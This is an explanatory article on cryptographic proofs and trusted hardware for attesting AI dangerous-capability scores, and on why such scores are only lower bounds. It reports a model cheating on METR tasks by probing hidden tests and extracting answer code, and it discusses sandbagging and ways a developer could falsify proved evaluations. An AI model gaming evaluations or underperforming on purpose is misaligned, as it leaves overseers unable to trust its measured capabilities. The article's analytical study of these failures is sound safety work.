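# What a Proved Dangerous-Capability Score Shows, and Why It Is Only a Lower Bound

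## Dangerous-capability tests and cryptographic proofs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do tasks that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. Developers of large language models run these tests during development and before release, and the results influence whether they release a model and with what safeguards. Outsiders usually must trust the reported results, because the developer keeps the model secret. In principle, a developer can use cryptography to publish a score with a mathematical proof that the hidden model obtained it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. But the proof covers only the test as the developer ran it, and the same model may do much better with other instructions, more tools or more computing time.

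### What a score decides

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Their tests for dangerous capabilities usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and autonomous AI research. The tests range from multiple-choice questions to trials in which novices attempt a task with and without a model's help.

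In a cyber test, for example, the evaluator sets up an isolated group of computers, plants a weakness in one of them, and stores a short string of characters, the flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. The language model gets a description of the target and works as an agent, issuing a command, reading the output, and using it to choose the next command. If the model submits the flag, the task counts as solved. The score is the share of tasks solved, such as 12 out of 40.

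Developers then use that number to help decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other developers have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would make a model too risky without further safeguards. One such threshold is the ability to give people with a basic technical background significant help in making and using weapons of mass destruction. Some frameworks require specified safeguards or security measures when a model reaches the threshold, while others require the developer to reassess the risk with safeguards in place. A law or regulation can also impose duties when a model reaches a threshold.

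These thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, so somebody has to judge which test results count as reaching them. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can do this roughly in stages. If a new model does worse on every test than an older one that the developer has already judged safe, testing may stop there. Otherwise the developer tests for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks. If the model has those skills, the developer may simulate a large part of an attack from end to end. A low score early on can therefore end the testing, so it is important to know why the score is low.

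### Elicitation

One reason may be how the evaluator ran the model. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, through better prompts or tools, more computing power, or fine-tuning (further training on examples chosen for the purpose). Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the program that feeds the model prompts, runs its tools, and manages its memory and attempts.

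For example, an evaluator might run the same task twice, asking a model to find a flag behind the login page of a small web application. In the first run, the evaluator pastes the application's source code into a bare prompt. The model names a plausible weakness in the login code but fails because it can't send anything to the application. In the second run, the evaluator puts the model in a scaffold that passes its commands to a real terminal, returns the error messages, and starts afresh after each failure, up to ten times. The model makes a mistake in its early attacks, reads the errors, and gets in on the fourth attempt. Its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, are the same in both runs.

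Retries alone can greatly increase the chance of success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Counting ten attempts as a success if any one works is fair for a break-in, since an attacker needs only one success and can usually tell whether an attempt worked.

An elicitation setup is one fixed combination of prompts, scaffold, tools, sampling settings (which control how random each word choice is) and computing budget. A score always describes a model used with a particular setup. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats proper elicitation as one of the things that make an assessment valid. It also describes ways to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or something else, such as refusing to answer or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on the evaluation).

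### Why prove a score at all

The simplest way to settle doubts about a score would be to give an outside evaluator the model. Developers rarely do this because the weights are very expensive to produce, competitors want them, and a thief could use them for the very purposes that the tests are meant to detect. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) observe that this kind of access goes mostly to evaluators with deep relationships to a developer. They know of no outside evaluator who has received the unprotected weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to keep a benchmark secret.

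Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service sends the developer every question in plain text, and the questions may then be used in later training, intentionally or not. Trask and colleagues cite work that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. A leak inflates the score on an ordinary benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test it could also lower the score, if the developer trained the model to refuse or fumble those specific questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, found that schemes for secure outside testing have mostly protected the developer's secrets and seldom the evaluator's.

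Outsiders must then rely on the developer's own word. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that as long as the weights are private, a dishonest provider can make up the outputs or the average. A developer can also report real results selectively. Trask and colleagues recall that a leading laboratory entered 27 private variants of a model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. That laboratory wanted a high score. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities has the same freedom to choose what to report, but it benefits from a low score, which spares it the cost of safeguards or a delayed release.

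### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes part of that freedom while keeping the weights hidden. The developer, called the prover, makes the proof, and a verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or an outside researcher, checks it.

The developer begins with a commitment, a short value computed from the weights. The commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later produce different weights that match it, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights. A plain hash, or digital fingerprint, of the weights is binding, but anyone with a candidate set of weights could check whether they match, so a hiding commitment also mixes in random numbers. The developer can commit to the prompts, the scaffold and the test questions in the same way.

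A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a proof must achieve when the statement is about a model's test result. An honest developer must always be able to convince an honest verifier. A developer who swaps in other weights, or claims a value that the committed weights do not attain, must have only a negligible chance of passing. The verifier must learn nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

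Anyone can check a calculation without seeing the numbers that went into it if the prover turns the calculation into algebra. A language model's computation is a very long list of additions, multiplications and table look-ups, and the prover can write the whole list as equations that hold only if every step is right. The prover also commits to the intermediate results, encoded as polynomials, and the verifier asks for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier draws the point from some 2¹²⁸ possibilities and *d* is in the millions, a false result has almost no chance of passing, so the verifier can make a few random checks instead of redoing the calculation. Random masking keeps the revealed values from leaking the weights. In most modern systems, a fixed public function replaces the verifier's random choices,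 so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish proofs of a single answer ("verifiable inference") from proofs of a reported metric on a declared test set ("verifiable testing"). A proved score belongs to verifiable testing. It is a test score with a proof that the committed model obtained it using the committed elicitation setup.

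This arrangement protects the weights well but the questions less so, because the developer has to run the model on the questions and therefore sees them. The verifier can, however, control the order of events. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test material, which stops the developer from tailoring the model to it. After the test, the material is no longer secret from the developer.

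### The hardware alternative

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can protect both secrets at once. It is hardware that isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program ran. In the mechanism Trask and colleagues describe, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for it. The chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so even the owner of the data centre cannot read it. It also computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with the key. The developer and the evaluator each check that the signed fingerprint matches the one they expect before sending in the weights and the questions. The enclave then releases the result without revealing either side's material to the other.

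An enclave requires trust in companies, whereas a proof needs only mathematics. If the chip's secrets leak, or the manufacturer and the cloud provider collude, the guarantee fails. But enclaves have become cheap. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran a compressed version of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors, at 21.7 times the cost of running the model on a graphics chip. Newer graphics chips have built-in enclave functions, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing the chip maker, Nvidia.

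### Genuine, or the best the model can do

A reader of a published score can ask whether the model really obtained it and, separately, whether the model can do better.

A proof addresses the concern that the developer made up the score or swapped the model. It does not show whether the model could do better under a different elicitation setup, either one that nobody tried or one that the developer tried and did not disclose. In the login page example, the developer could prove that the model failed the task with the bare prompt, and the proof would be sound even though the model could still break in. Enclaves have the same limit because they attest only to the program that ran. Liang and colleagues similarly warn that their certificates are evidence about one specific property, not a broader guarantee of a model's safety.

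### How far practice has come

Proved evaluations of frontier models are still a proposal, and only separate parts of them exist. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a dangerous-capability score for a closed frontier model.

South and colleagues showed in 2024 that evaluation results can be proved while the model's weights stay hidden, but they did so on small models: simple statistical ones such as linear regression and random forests, several kinds of small neural network, and small language models patterned on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Liang and colleagues come closer to what an auditor would want because they let the auditor choose the test material, and they report a proving time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. That figure is the sum of separate measurements of the model's component operations, made on synthetic numbers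 and for a text of only 512 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). By default, their proofs certify how well the model predicts a text, which is much simpler to prove than an agent's success at a break-in.

Single answers from larger models can now be proved. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens of output and context from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The system is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. However, anyone can download that model, and FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, while an agent can easily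 use many times that many on a single cyber task. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove individual responses from commercial services without disclosing the weights or changing how the provider runs the model. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it would be wise to wait until others have reproduced it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still classed industry systems for proving language-model output as early-stage infrastructure.

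Work with enclaves has progressed further. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that outside organisations had tested one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that Google could not see. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software ran that trial, describes an earlier one it also ran in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The earlier trial, in 2024 with staff of Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material.

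The 2026 pilot made real progress on keeping questions secret, but it was not a dangerous-capability evaluation in the sense used here. The evaluators' prompts tried to get harmful content out of the model, on subjects from weapons to self-harm, which tests its safeguards more than its skill. Trask and colleagues, half of them Google staff, also acknowledge gaps in the chain of trust. Part of Google's code for running the model was closed to inspection, and AVERI, one of the two evaluators, knew this. Outsiders could not rebuild the exact system software to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report, so Google vouched for part of the evidence in a test of its own model.

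## What the proof establishes and what it leaves out

A proved score is a claim about one particular calculation. As a formula, the claim is:

∃ *W*, *r* : Com(*W*, *r*) = *C* and (1/*n*) · Σᵢ *g*(*xᵢ*, Run(*W*, *e*, *xᵢ*)) = *s*

The proof shows that some weights *W* open the commitment *C* and, when run with elicitation setup *e* on tasks *x*₁ to *xₙ*, give outputs with an average grade of *s*. Opening a commitment means producing the data that match it, which are the weights and *r*, the random number that the developer mixed in. The grading rule *g* gives each output a mark, such as 1 for the right flag and 0 for anything else. With that rule, a model that solves 12 of 40 cyber tasks has *s* = 0.3.

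| Item | What it is | Public or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | Commitment to the weights | Public |
| *x*₁ to *xₙ* | Tasks | Usually public |
| *e* | Elicitation setup | Public, or hidden behind its own commitment |
| *g* | Grading rule | Public |
| *s* | Score | Public |
| Architecture | Number, type and size of the model's layers | Usually public |
| *W* and *r* | Weights and random number | Hidden |
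| Activations | Intermediate results of the calculation | Hidden |
| Outputs | What the model wrote | Depends on how the developer combines the proofs |

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) gives the equivalent condition for a single answer. The verifier accepts exactly when some weights open the commitment and make the declared architecture produce that answer. Liang and colleagues prove a statement of the same form about a fixed text that the model reads once. An agent's score is harder to prove because everything the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the statement has to cover a long chain of steps.

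With some hiding commitments, every set of weights matches *C* for some *r*, so proving only that a matching *W* and *r* exist would be too weak. A sound proof therefore also shows that the developer knows a matching *W* and *r*. Because the commitment is binding, this ties the developer to one model.

Many closed developers keep their model's architecture secret, but South and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs reveal its general type. Hiding the other items limits what the verifier learns. If *e* is hidden, the verifier learns that some fixed setup produced the score, but can't tell whether it was a bare prompt or a carefully built scaffold. South and colleagues note that a score on hidden tasks carries no information by itself. It becomes useful if two models are given the same hidden test, or if somebody proves separate facts about the questions. In *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for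 private benchmarks, the owner of a secret test publishes a commitment to it and later proves that the evaluation used the same test that auditors had examined.

The formula has a single value only if the statement also fixes the sampling randomness, the replies from the model's tools and the exact grading procedure.

### From a model to an attestation

In 2024, South and colleagues set out a full procedure for making such a claim. Newer systems can handle far larger models, but its outline is still a good guide to the work involved.

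1. The developer compiles the model. It saves the model in ONNX, a standard file format, and a program called ezkl translates each operation into equations. This also produces a large key for making proofs and a small key for checking them.
2. The developer commits to the weights by computing a hash of them, which will appear in every proof.
3. The developer runs the test in the ordinary way and records each input and output. The slow cryptographic work can wait until afterwards.
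4. The developer proves each recorded inference (one run of the model on one input). The weights enter the proof as a secret and the input as a public value, and the finished proof contains the output and the hash. A language model needs one proof for every token it writes. Because the whole text already exists by this stage, the developer can make these proofs in parallel.
5. The developer aggregates the proofs into a single attestation.

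South and colleagues describe three ways to do the last step. The simplest is to publish all the proofs in a bundle, from which anyone can calculate the score. Readers can also look for patterns that don't show in the average, such as a face recognition system with good overall accuracy doing much worse on some groups of people. But the bundle exposes every output, which in a dangerous-capability test could include working attack code.

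Alternatively, the developer can make another proof that all the individual proofs are valid, then publish it with the combined outputs. This takes more computation and exposes just as much. To keep the outputs private, the developer has to prove the grading as well and release only the score. Somebody then has to check the grading code. How hard the grading is to prove depends on the test. Grading a multiple-choice answer or a flag only requires comparing two short strings. For HumanEval, a test in which models write computer programs, the proof would have to cover running each program, which South and colleagues consider much harder. A test of biological knowledge in which human experts mark long written answers would be harder still, since no set of equations describes their judgment.

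At the time, even small models were a struggle. Proving one inference of a language model with 250,000 parameters took 46 minutes.

South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A provider could train a model to do well on one benchmark, prove the score, and serve that same model to its customers. Every check would pass even if the model were bad at everything else. A proof would also certify the low score of a model trained to do badly on a dangerous-capability test.

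### Later designs

Some later work addresses contamination, the leakage of test material into training data. The usual defence is to keep the whole test secret, but then everyone has to trust the organiser to run and grade it properly. *P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang et al., ICML 2026) publishes the problems and keeps only the answers private. A model provider submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answer is correct, and anyone can check the proof without learning the answer.

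This works for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Zhao and colleagues use two kinds. In Boolean satisfiability, the model must find true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. In the discrete logarithm problem, it must find which power of a known number equals a given result, in a form of arithmetic where that is hard to do. They report that the scheme separates stronger frontier models from weaker ones and that the proofs are practical to make.

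The proof in P4Bench shows that an answer is correct, but not which model found it. It also certifies only successes, so if a developer who wants a low score submits nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed or the developer withheld its answer. A proved score like the one in the formula is better suited to dangerous capabilities because it averages over all *n* tasks, including the failures.

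The trusted-hardware design of Schnabl and colleagues is closer to a proved score, with a signature from the chip in place of a mathematical proof. It has three stages:

- In an optional preparation stage, the enclave compresses the model and publishes a signed record that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed copy.
- In the audit, the enclave runs the auditor's code and questions on the model. It then publishes the result in a public log, with a signed record that ties it to the hashes of the model, code and questions.
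- When a member of the public later uses the model, a new enclave loads it only if its hash matches the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues tested their prototype on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts from each. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.4% in the enclave. It scored 52.6% and 48.6% in two runs outside the enclave, and they attribute these small differences to random sampling. The same model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics chip, which they attribute to higher precision and a different limit on text length. They also cite a published score of 66.7% for the model when the prompt includes five worked examples, and attribute that further gain to the prompting. An attestation of 51.4% would be genuine, but a reader who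 took it as a measure of what Llama-3.1-8B can do would underestimate it by about 15 points.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the design to assessing funding proposals, where applicants write the input and might hide instructions to the model in it. The paper favors hardware because zero-knowledge proofs still seem to require too much computation for routine use with models of that size.

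### The proved model and the model people use

The proved calculation may differ from the one that produces answers for the public, partly because the two use different number formats. Language models normally calculate in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and lets the decimal point move, while proof systems work with whole numbers. The prover therefore multiplies the weights by a fixed factor, rounds them, and proves the calculation on this fixed-point copy, as South and colleagues and Liang and colleagues do.

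Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how closely such a copy follows the original. They work for TrueOpen, which is building a network that will use their protocol, but they report the protocol's weaknesses in unusual detail. Their first fixed-point copy of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, stored the values passed between layers with only 12 bits of precision, and its output was nonsense. A proof about this copy could still have been valid, because the equations describe only the copy.

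With about 24 bits, the copy did much better. Lim and Yong ran both versions on 334,705 positions in a standard collection of text and compared their top tokens, the ones each version rated most likely to come next. The two agreed 84.8 to 84.9% of the time, depending on how Lim and Yong had calibrated the copy. The copy was only slightly worse at predicting the text, and its top token was correct 49.2% of the time, against 50.5% for the original. But small differences build up when a model writes. When both versions continued 16 short prompts for eight tokens each, their continuations were identical for only five prompts.

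An agent may write thousands of tokens in a cyber task, and one different token can change a command and everything that follows. So the copy may fail a task that the original would solve, or the reverse. Lim and Yong measured text prediction rather than scores on such tests, so the effect on a score is unknown. A developer could avoid the problem by serving the fixed-point copy to the public. If it serves the original, it can publish a comparison of the two, but outsiders can't repeat that comparison without the secret weights.

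The equations also allow some error. Lim and Yong's system accepts any result within a set margin for normalization, an operation that rescales values inside the model. Lim and Yong have not proved that every result within the margin leads to the same tokens, and they cite constructed networks in which small deviations in each layer steer the final output.

The proof may also cover only part of the calculation. Lim and Yong cut the calculation into chunks, and the prover commits to the values at every boundary between them. A random draw then decides which chunks to prove. On TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. With Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, they proved five of 163 chunks, for a text of at most eight tokens. Two of the five were the first and last chunks, which tie the calculation to the question and the answer. The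 other three came from a random draw among the remaining 161.

If exactly one of those 161 chunks is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9%. More generally, if *b* of *M* chunks are false and the draw picks *k*, the chance of missing all the false ones is

C(*M* − *b*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *a*. Drawing 20 chunks would raise the chance of catching a single false one to 12.4%. It would take 37 independent checks of the same falsified calculation to reach a 50% chance of catching it with three draws each, and 160 checks to reach 95%. All of this assumes that the prover can't predict the draw or try again until it gets a convenient one.

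These odds are poor protection against a developer that wants a low score, because a single false chunk could spoil an answer. The developer could alter the values at one boundary and calculate everything after it correctly, which leaves one false chunk and a valid ending. Proving every chunk prevents this. Lim and Yong did so for TinyLlama but not for the 70-billion-parameter model, and they did not measure how closely the fixed-point copy of the larger model matched the original. Their prototype is also not zero-knowledge, so its proofs might leak information about the weights.

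A commitment applies to particular weights, not to a product name or level of quality. A developer could commit to a weak model, prove its low score, and release a stronger model under the same name. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. As a remedy, they suggest that users send back answers they have received and challenge the provider to prove that the committed weights can produce them. The signed records of Schnabl and colleagues make this check automatic for each answer. With either method, the process has to start again whenever the developer updates the model, because new weights need a new commitment and a new score. Even a model's real size can remain in doubt. Gong and colleagues showed that a provider can commit to weights that fit a large declared architecture, and pass verification,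 while performing only the computation of a much smaller model.

### Outside the statement

Suppose that none of these problems arises. The developer proves every step, serves exactly the weights it committed to, and uses the same arithmetic throughout. The formula still contains only one *W* and one *e*. In the earlier example of the login page, where the model failed with a bare prompt, the proved statement would contain nothing about:

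- other prompts, such as one that suggests which kinds of weakness to look for;
- other tools, such as a terminal in which the model could try out its attacks;
- larger budgets, such as ten attempts instead of one, or more room to reason before each command;
- altered weights, such as those that the developer or a thief could get by fine-tuning *W* on examples of successful break-ins.

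## Why the score is a lower bound, and when it is not even that

A model may solve tasks with another setup that it failed in the proved run, and its successes in that run still count. Evaluators therefore call the score a lower bound on what the model can do. We can use a little notation to state exactly what the score bounds.

### A floor without a ceiling

Let *s*(*M*, *e*) be the score of model *M* on a given test under elicitation setup *e*. Let *B* be a budget, meaning a limit on the computing, tools and expert effort that someone can put into getting a good result. The elicited capability, *C*(*M*, *B*), is the best score that the model reaches with any setup within that budget. (The letter *C* on its own still stands for the commitment to the weights.) If *e* lies within *B*, then

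*s*(*M*, *e*) ≤ max { *s*(*M*, *e*′) : *e*′ within *B* } = *C*(*M*, *B*)

because a maximum is never smaller than any of the values it ranges over. The elicitation gap, *C*(*M*, *B*) − *s*(*M*, *e*), can be zero but never negative. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so anything it adds comes on top of *C*(*M*, *B*).

The budget that matters depends on the danger. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that for misuse, evaluators only need to worry about what human attackers could get out of the model. But an AI system acting on its own against its developer's wishes might use abilities that no evaluator found. The budget can also grow after the test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) gives the example of a model that later uses newer models as tools.

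Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at a score of 50%, and the developer proves that its model solved 76 of 200 cyber tasks, or 38%. The proof shows that *C*(*M*, *B*) is at least 38% on this test, but not that it is below 50%.

Suppose two models, *M*₁ and *M*₂, give the same output for every input that comes up in the committed test, including the replies from their tools, but differ on other inputs. Both therefore solve the same 76 tasks. *M*₁ solves no more than 76 under any other setup, but *M*₂ solves 180, or 90%, when the prompt suggests which kinds of weakness to look for.

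With either model, the developer can prove that a committed model scored 38% on these tasks with this setup, and the verifier will run the same check and accept. The commitments to the two models differ, but they are hiding, so the verifier can't tell from them which model the developer has. Any ceiling the verifier derived from the proof would have to hold for *M*₂ too, so it couldn't be lower than 90%. *M*₂ could equally have been a model that solved all 200 tasks with the hint, so the only safe ceiling is 100%, which the verifier knew before the test began.

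A zero-knowledge proof of the score reveals nothing about how the model behaves on other prompts. Cryptographers define zero knowledge using an imaginary program called a simulator, which doesn't have the weights but may do things that a real prover can't, such as learning the verifier's random choices in advance. A proof is zero-knowledge if the simulator can produce something that the verifier can't tell apart from a real proof. The simulator has no information about that behavior, so a real proof can't contain any either. To learn more, the verifier needs a proof of a different statement.

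Real models don't differ in such arbitrary ways, and a verifier may have good reasons, such as experience with similar models, to doubt that a model that scored 38% could reach 90%. But those reasons come from outside the proof.

### One setup or every setup

A single run can prove that a model can score 50%, because only one setup within *B* has to give at least 50%. Proving that the model cannot score 50% requires ruling out every setup within *B*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can check them all.

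Developers instead argue that a model lacks the dangerous capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The developer maps each capability threshold to a score on a set of tests. If the model scores lower, the developer argues that it lacks the capability and needs no safeguards against misuse. Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that outsiders will fail to cause harm because the developer's own testers failed, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. To compensate, they give their safeguard testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

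Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this can ever yield a firm upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance. They add that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might pick up the missing skills from material in its prompt. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, are more willing to let good results support a release. But they treat the tests as a lower bound on the risk even when a model shows no dangerous abilities without its safeguards and reliably refuses dangerous requests with them.

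Developers sometimes speak of upper bounds. In the introduction to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI says it ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". It later calls the same tests a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or another scaffold could bring out more capability. The two descriptions are compatible if the upper bound refers only to reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had already replaced single scores with curves across that setting. The top of such a curve is the best score at any reasoning effort with the other settings fixed, so *C*(*M*, *B*) may be higher.

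Counting refusals as correct gives another partial upper bound. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. But the model had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI calls this a conservative upper bound on performance. The adjusted score fully accounts for refusals, but not for questions that the model tried and got wrong, some of which it might get right with a different prompt.

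### What 76 out of 200 supports

The proof in the example covers an exact count, 76 successes on 200 particular tasks. A regulator cares more about the wider population of tasks that these 200 represent, and there the count is only an estimate. If the tasks are a random sample, the regulator can calculate a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit:

0.38 − 1.645 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.38 − 0.056 ≈ 0.32

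The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard errors above the mean. So if the model could solve fewer than 32% of all such tasks with this setup, a result of 76 or higher would occur less than about 5% of the time.

The limit depends on how the tasks were chosen, which the proof doesn't cover. If the 200 tasks were 20 groups of ten near-copies, and the model tended to solve all or none of each group, the test would give about as much information as 20 separate tasks, and the limit would drop to roughly 20%. If the developer had picked tasks it expected the model to fail, the calculation would be meaningless.

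The same arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.38 + 0.056, or about 44%. This limit applies only to the model's success rate with setup *e*, so it doesn't show that the model is safely below the 50% threshold. It accounts for bad luck in the choice of tasks but not for a bad prompt. With 20,000 tasks instead of 200, the same score would have limits of about 37.4% and 38.6%, and the model might still reach 90% with a better setup.

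### How cheating changed a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Treating 38% as a lower bound assumes that all 76 successes are real. If some are not, the true figure could be lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time. Length here means how long a skilled human needs, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

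1. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. It tries out scaffolds for the model on a small development set of tasks and fixes any spurious failures.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.
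4. It searches the runs for cheating with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.
5. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. With METR's standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested. In one task, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

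The result depended heavily on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual practice) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in that row is so wide. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

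METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best models of its time and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

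The figure of 11.3 hours comes closest to a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of those tasks if it hadn't cheated. If METR missed any cheating, even this figure would be too high. METR believes that the wording of the scaffold's prompts and the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Changing the setup can therefore change both how many successes there are and how many of them are genuine.

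In a cyber test, it can be hard to say what counts as cheating. A model that breaks into the grading program and copies the flag has not attacked the intended target, but it has found and exploited a weakness in a computer system. An evaluator might reasonably fail the run and still count it as a warning.

### Leaked answers, lucky runs and unrealistic tasks

A model can also succeed because it has seen the answers. If its training data contained the solutions to 30 of the 200 tasks and it reproduced all of them, it solved only 46 of the other 170. That is 27%, which is below the supposed lower limit of 32%. In OpenAI's report on Astra, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the model had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems when it did not write out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noted that this kind of contamination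 may have inflated its estimate for Astra.

OpenAI tries to avoid contamination by using material that has never been public, including unpublished experimental data and laboratory procedures that scientists wrote down for the purpose. In a test on a well-studied protein, it also left the best-known variants out of the scored questions.

Luck can distort a score as much as leaked answers can. Because of random sampling, the same model with the same prompts may solve 60 tasks in one run and 70 in the next. A model with a 32% chance of solving each of the 200 tasks has only about a 4% chance of solving 76 or more in a given run. If the developer runs the test 20 times and reports the best result, that chance rises to about 58%. The inequality still holds if a lucky set of random numbers counts as part of the setup, but *C*(*M*, *B*) then includes luck that nobody could repeat on new tasks.

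Selecting the best of several setups is different, because *C*(*M*, *B*) is itself the best over all setups. On the protein test, where 1 is a perfect prediction, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the cautious choice in a test for danger. The best setup may still have led partly by chance, so the evaluator should test it again on new tasks. METR's separate development and test sets serve this purpose.

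A developer that wants to stay below a threshold has the opposite incentive, to report its worst run. If its model has a 38% chance on each task, the worst of 20 runs will score around 32%, which is still a valid lower bound but a looser one. Leaked answers and cheating by the model push the score up whatever the developer wants, so they are the more likely reasons for a dangerous-capability score to be too high.

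An accurate score can still be a poor guide to real harm. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when scoring considers the overall quality of the work instead of relying on automatic checks. Test networks also usually lack the staff who might notice an intruder on a real network. Solving 38% of the test tasks therefore doesn't imply a 38% chance of breaking into a company.

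A test can also underestimate a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart warn that tests may be too narrow, and that a model may do much better in the real world by using approaches that evaluators never tried. In one OpenAI test, a model predicts laboratory measurements of how existing viruses enter cells. OpenAI acknowledges that this task is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands in for. A model that scores low on such a substitute could be better or worse at the real task than its score suggests.

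### What a proof would catch

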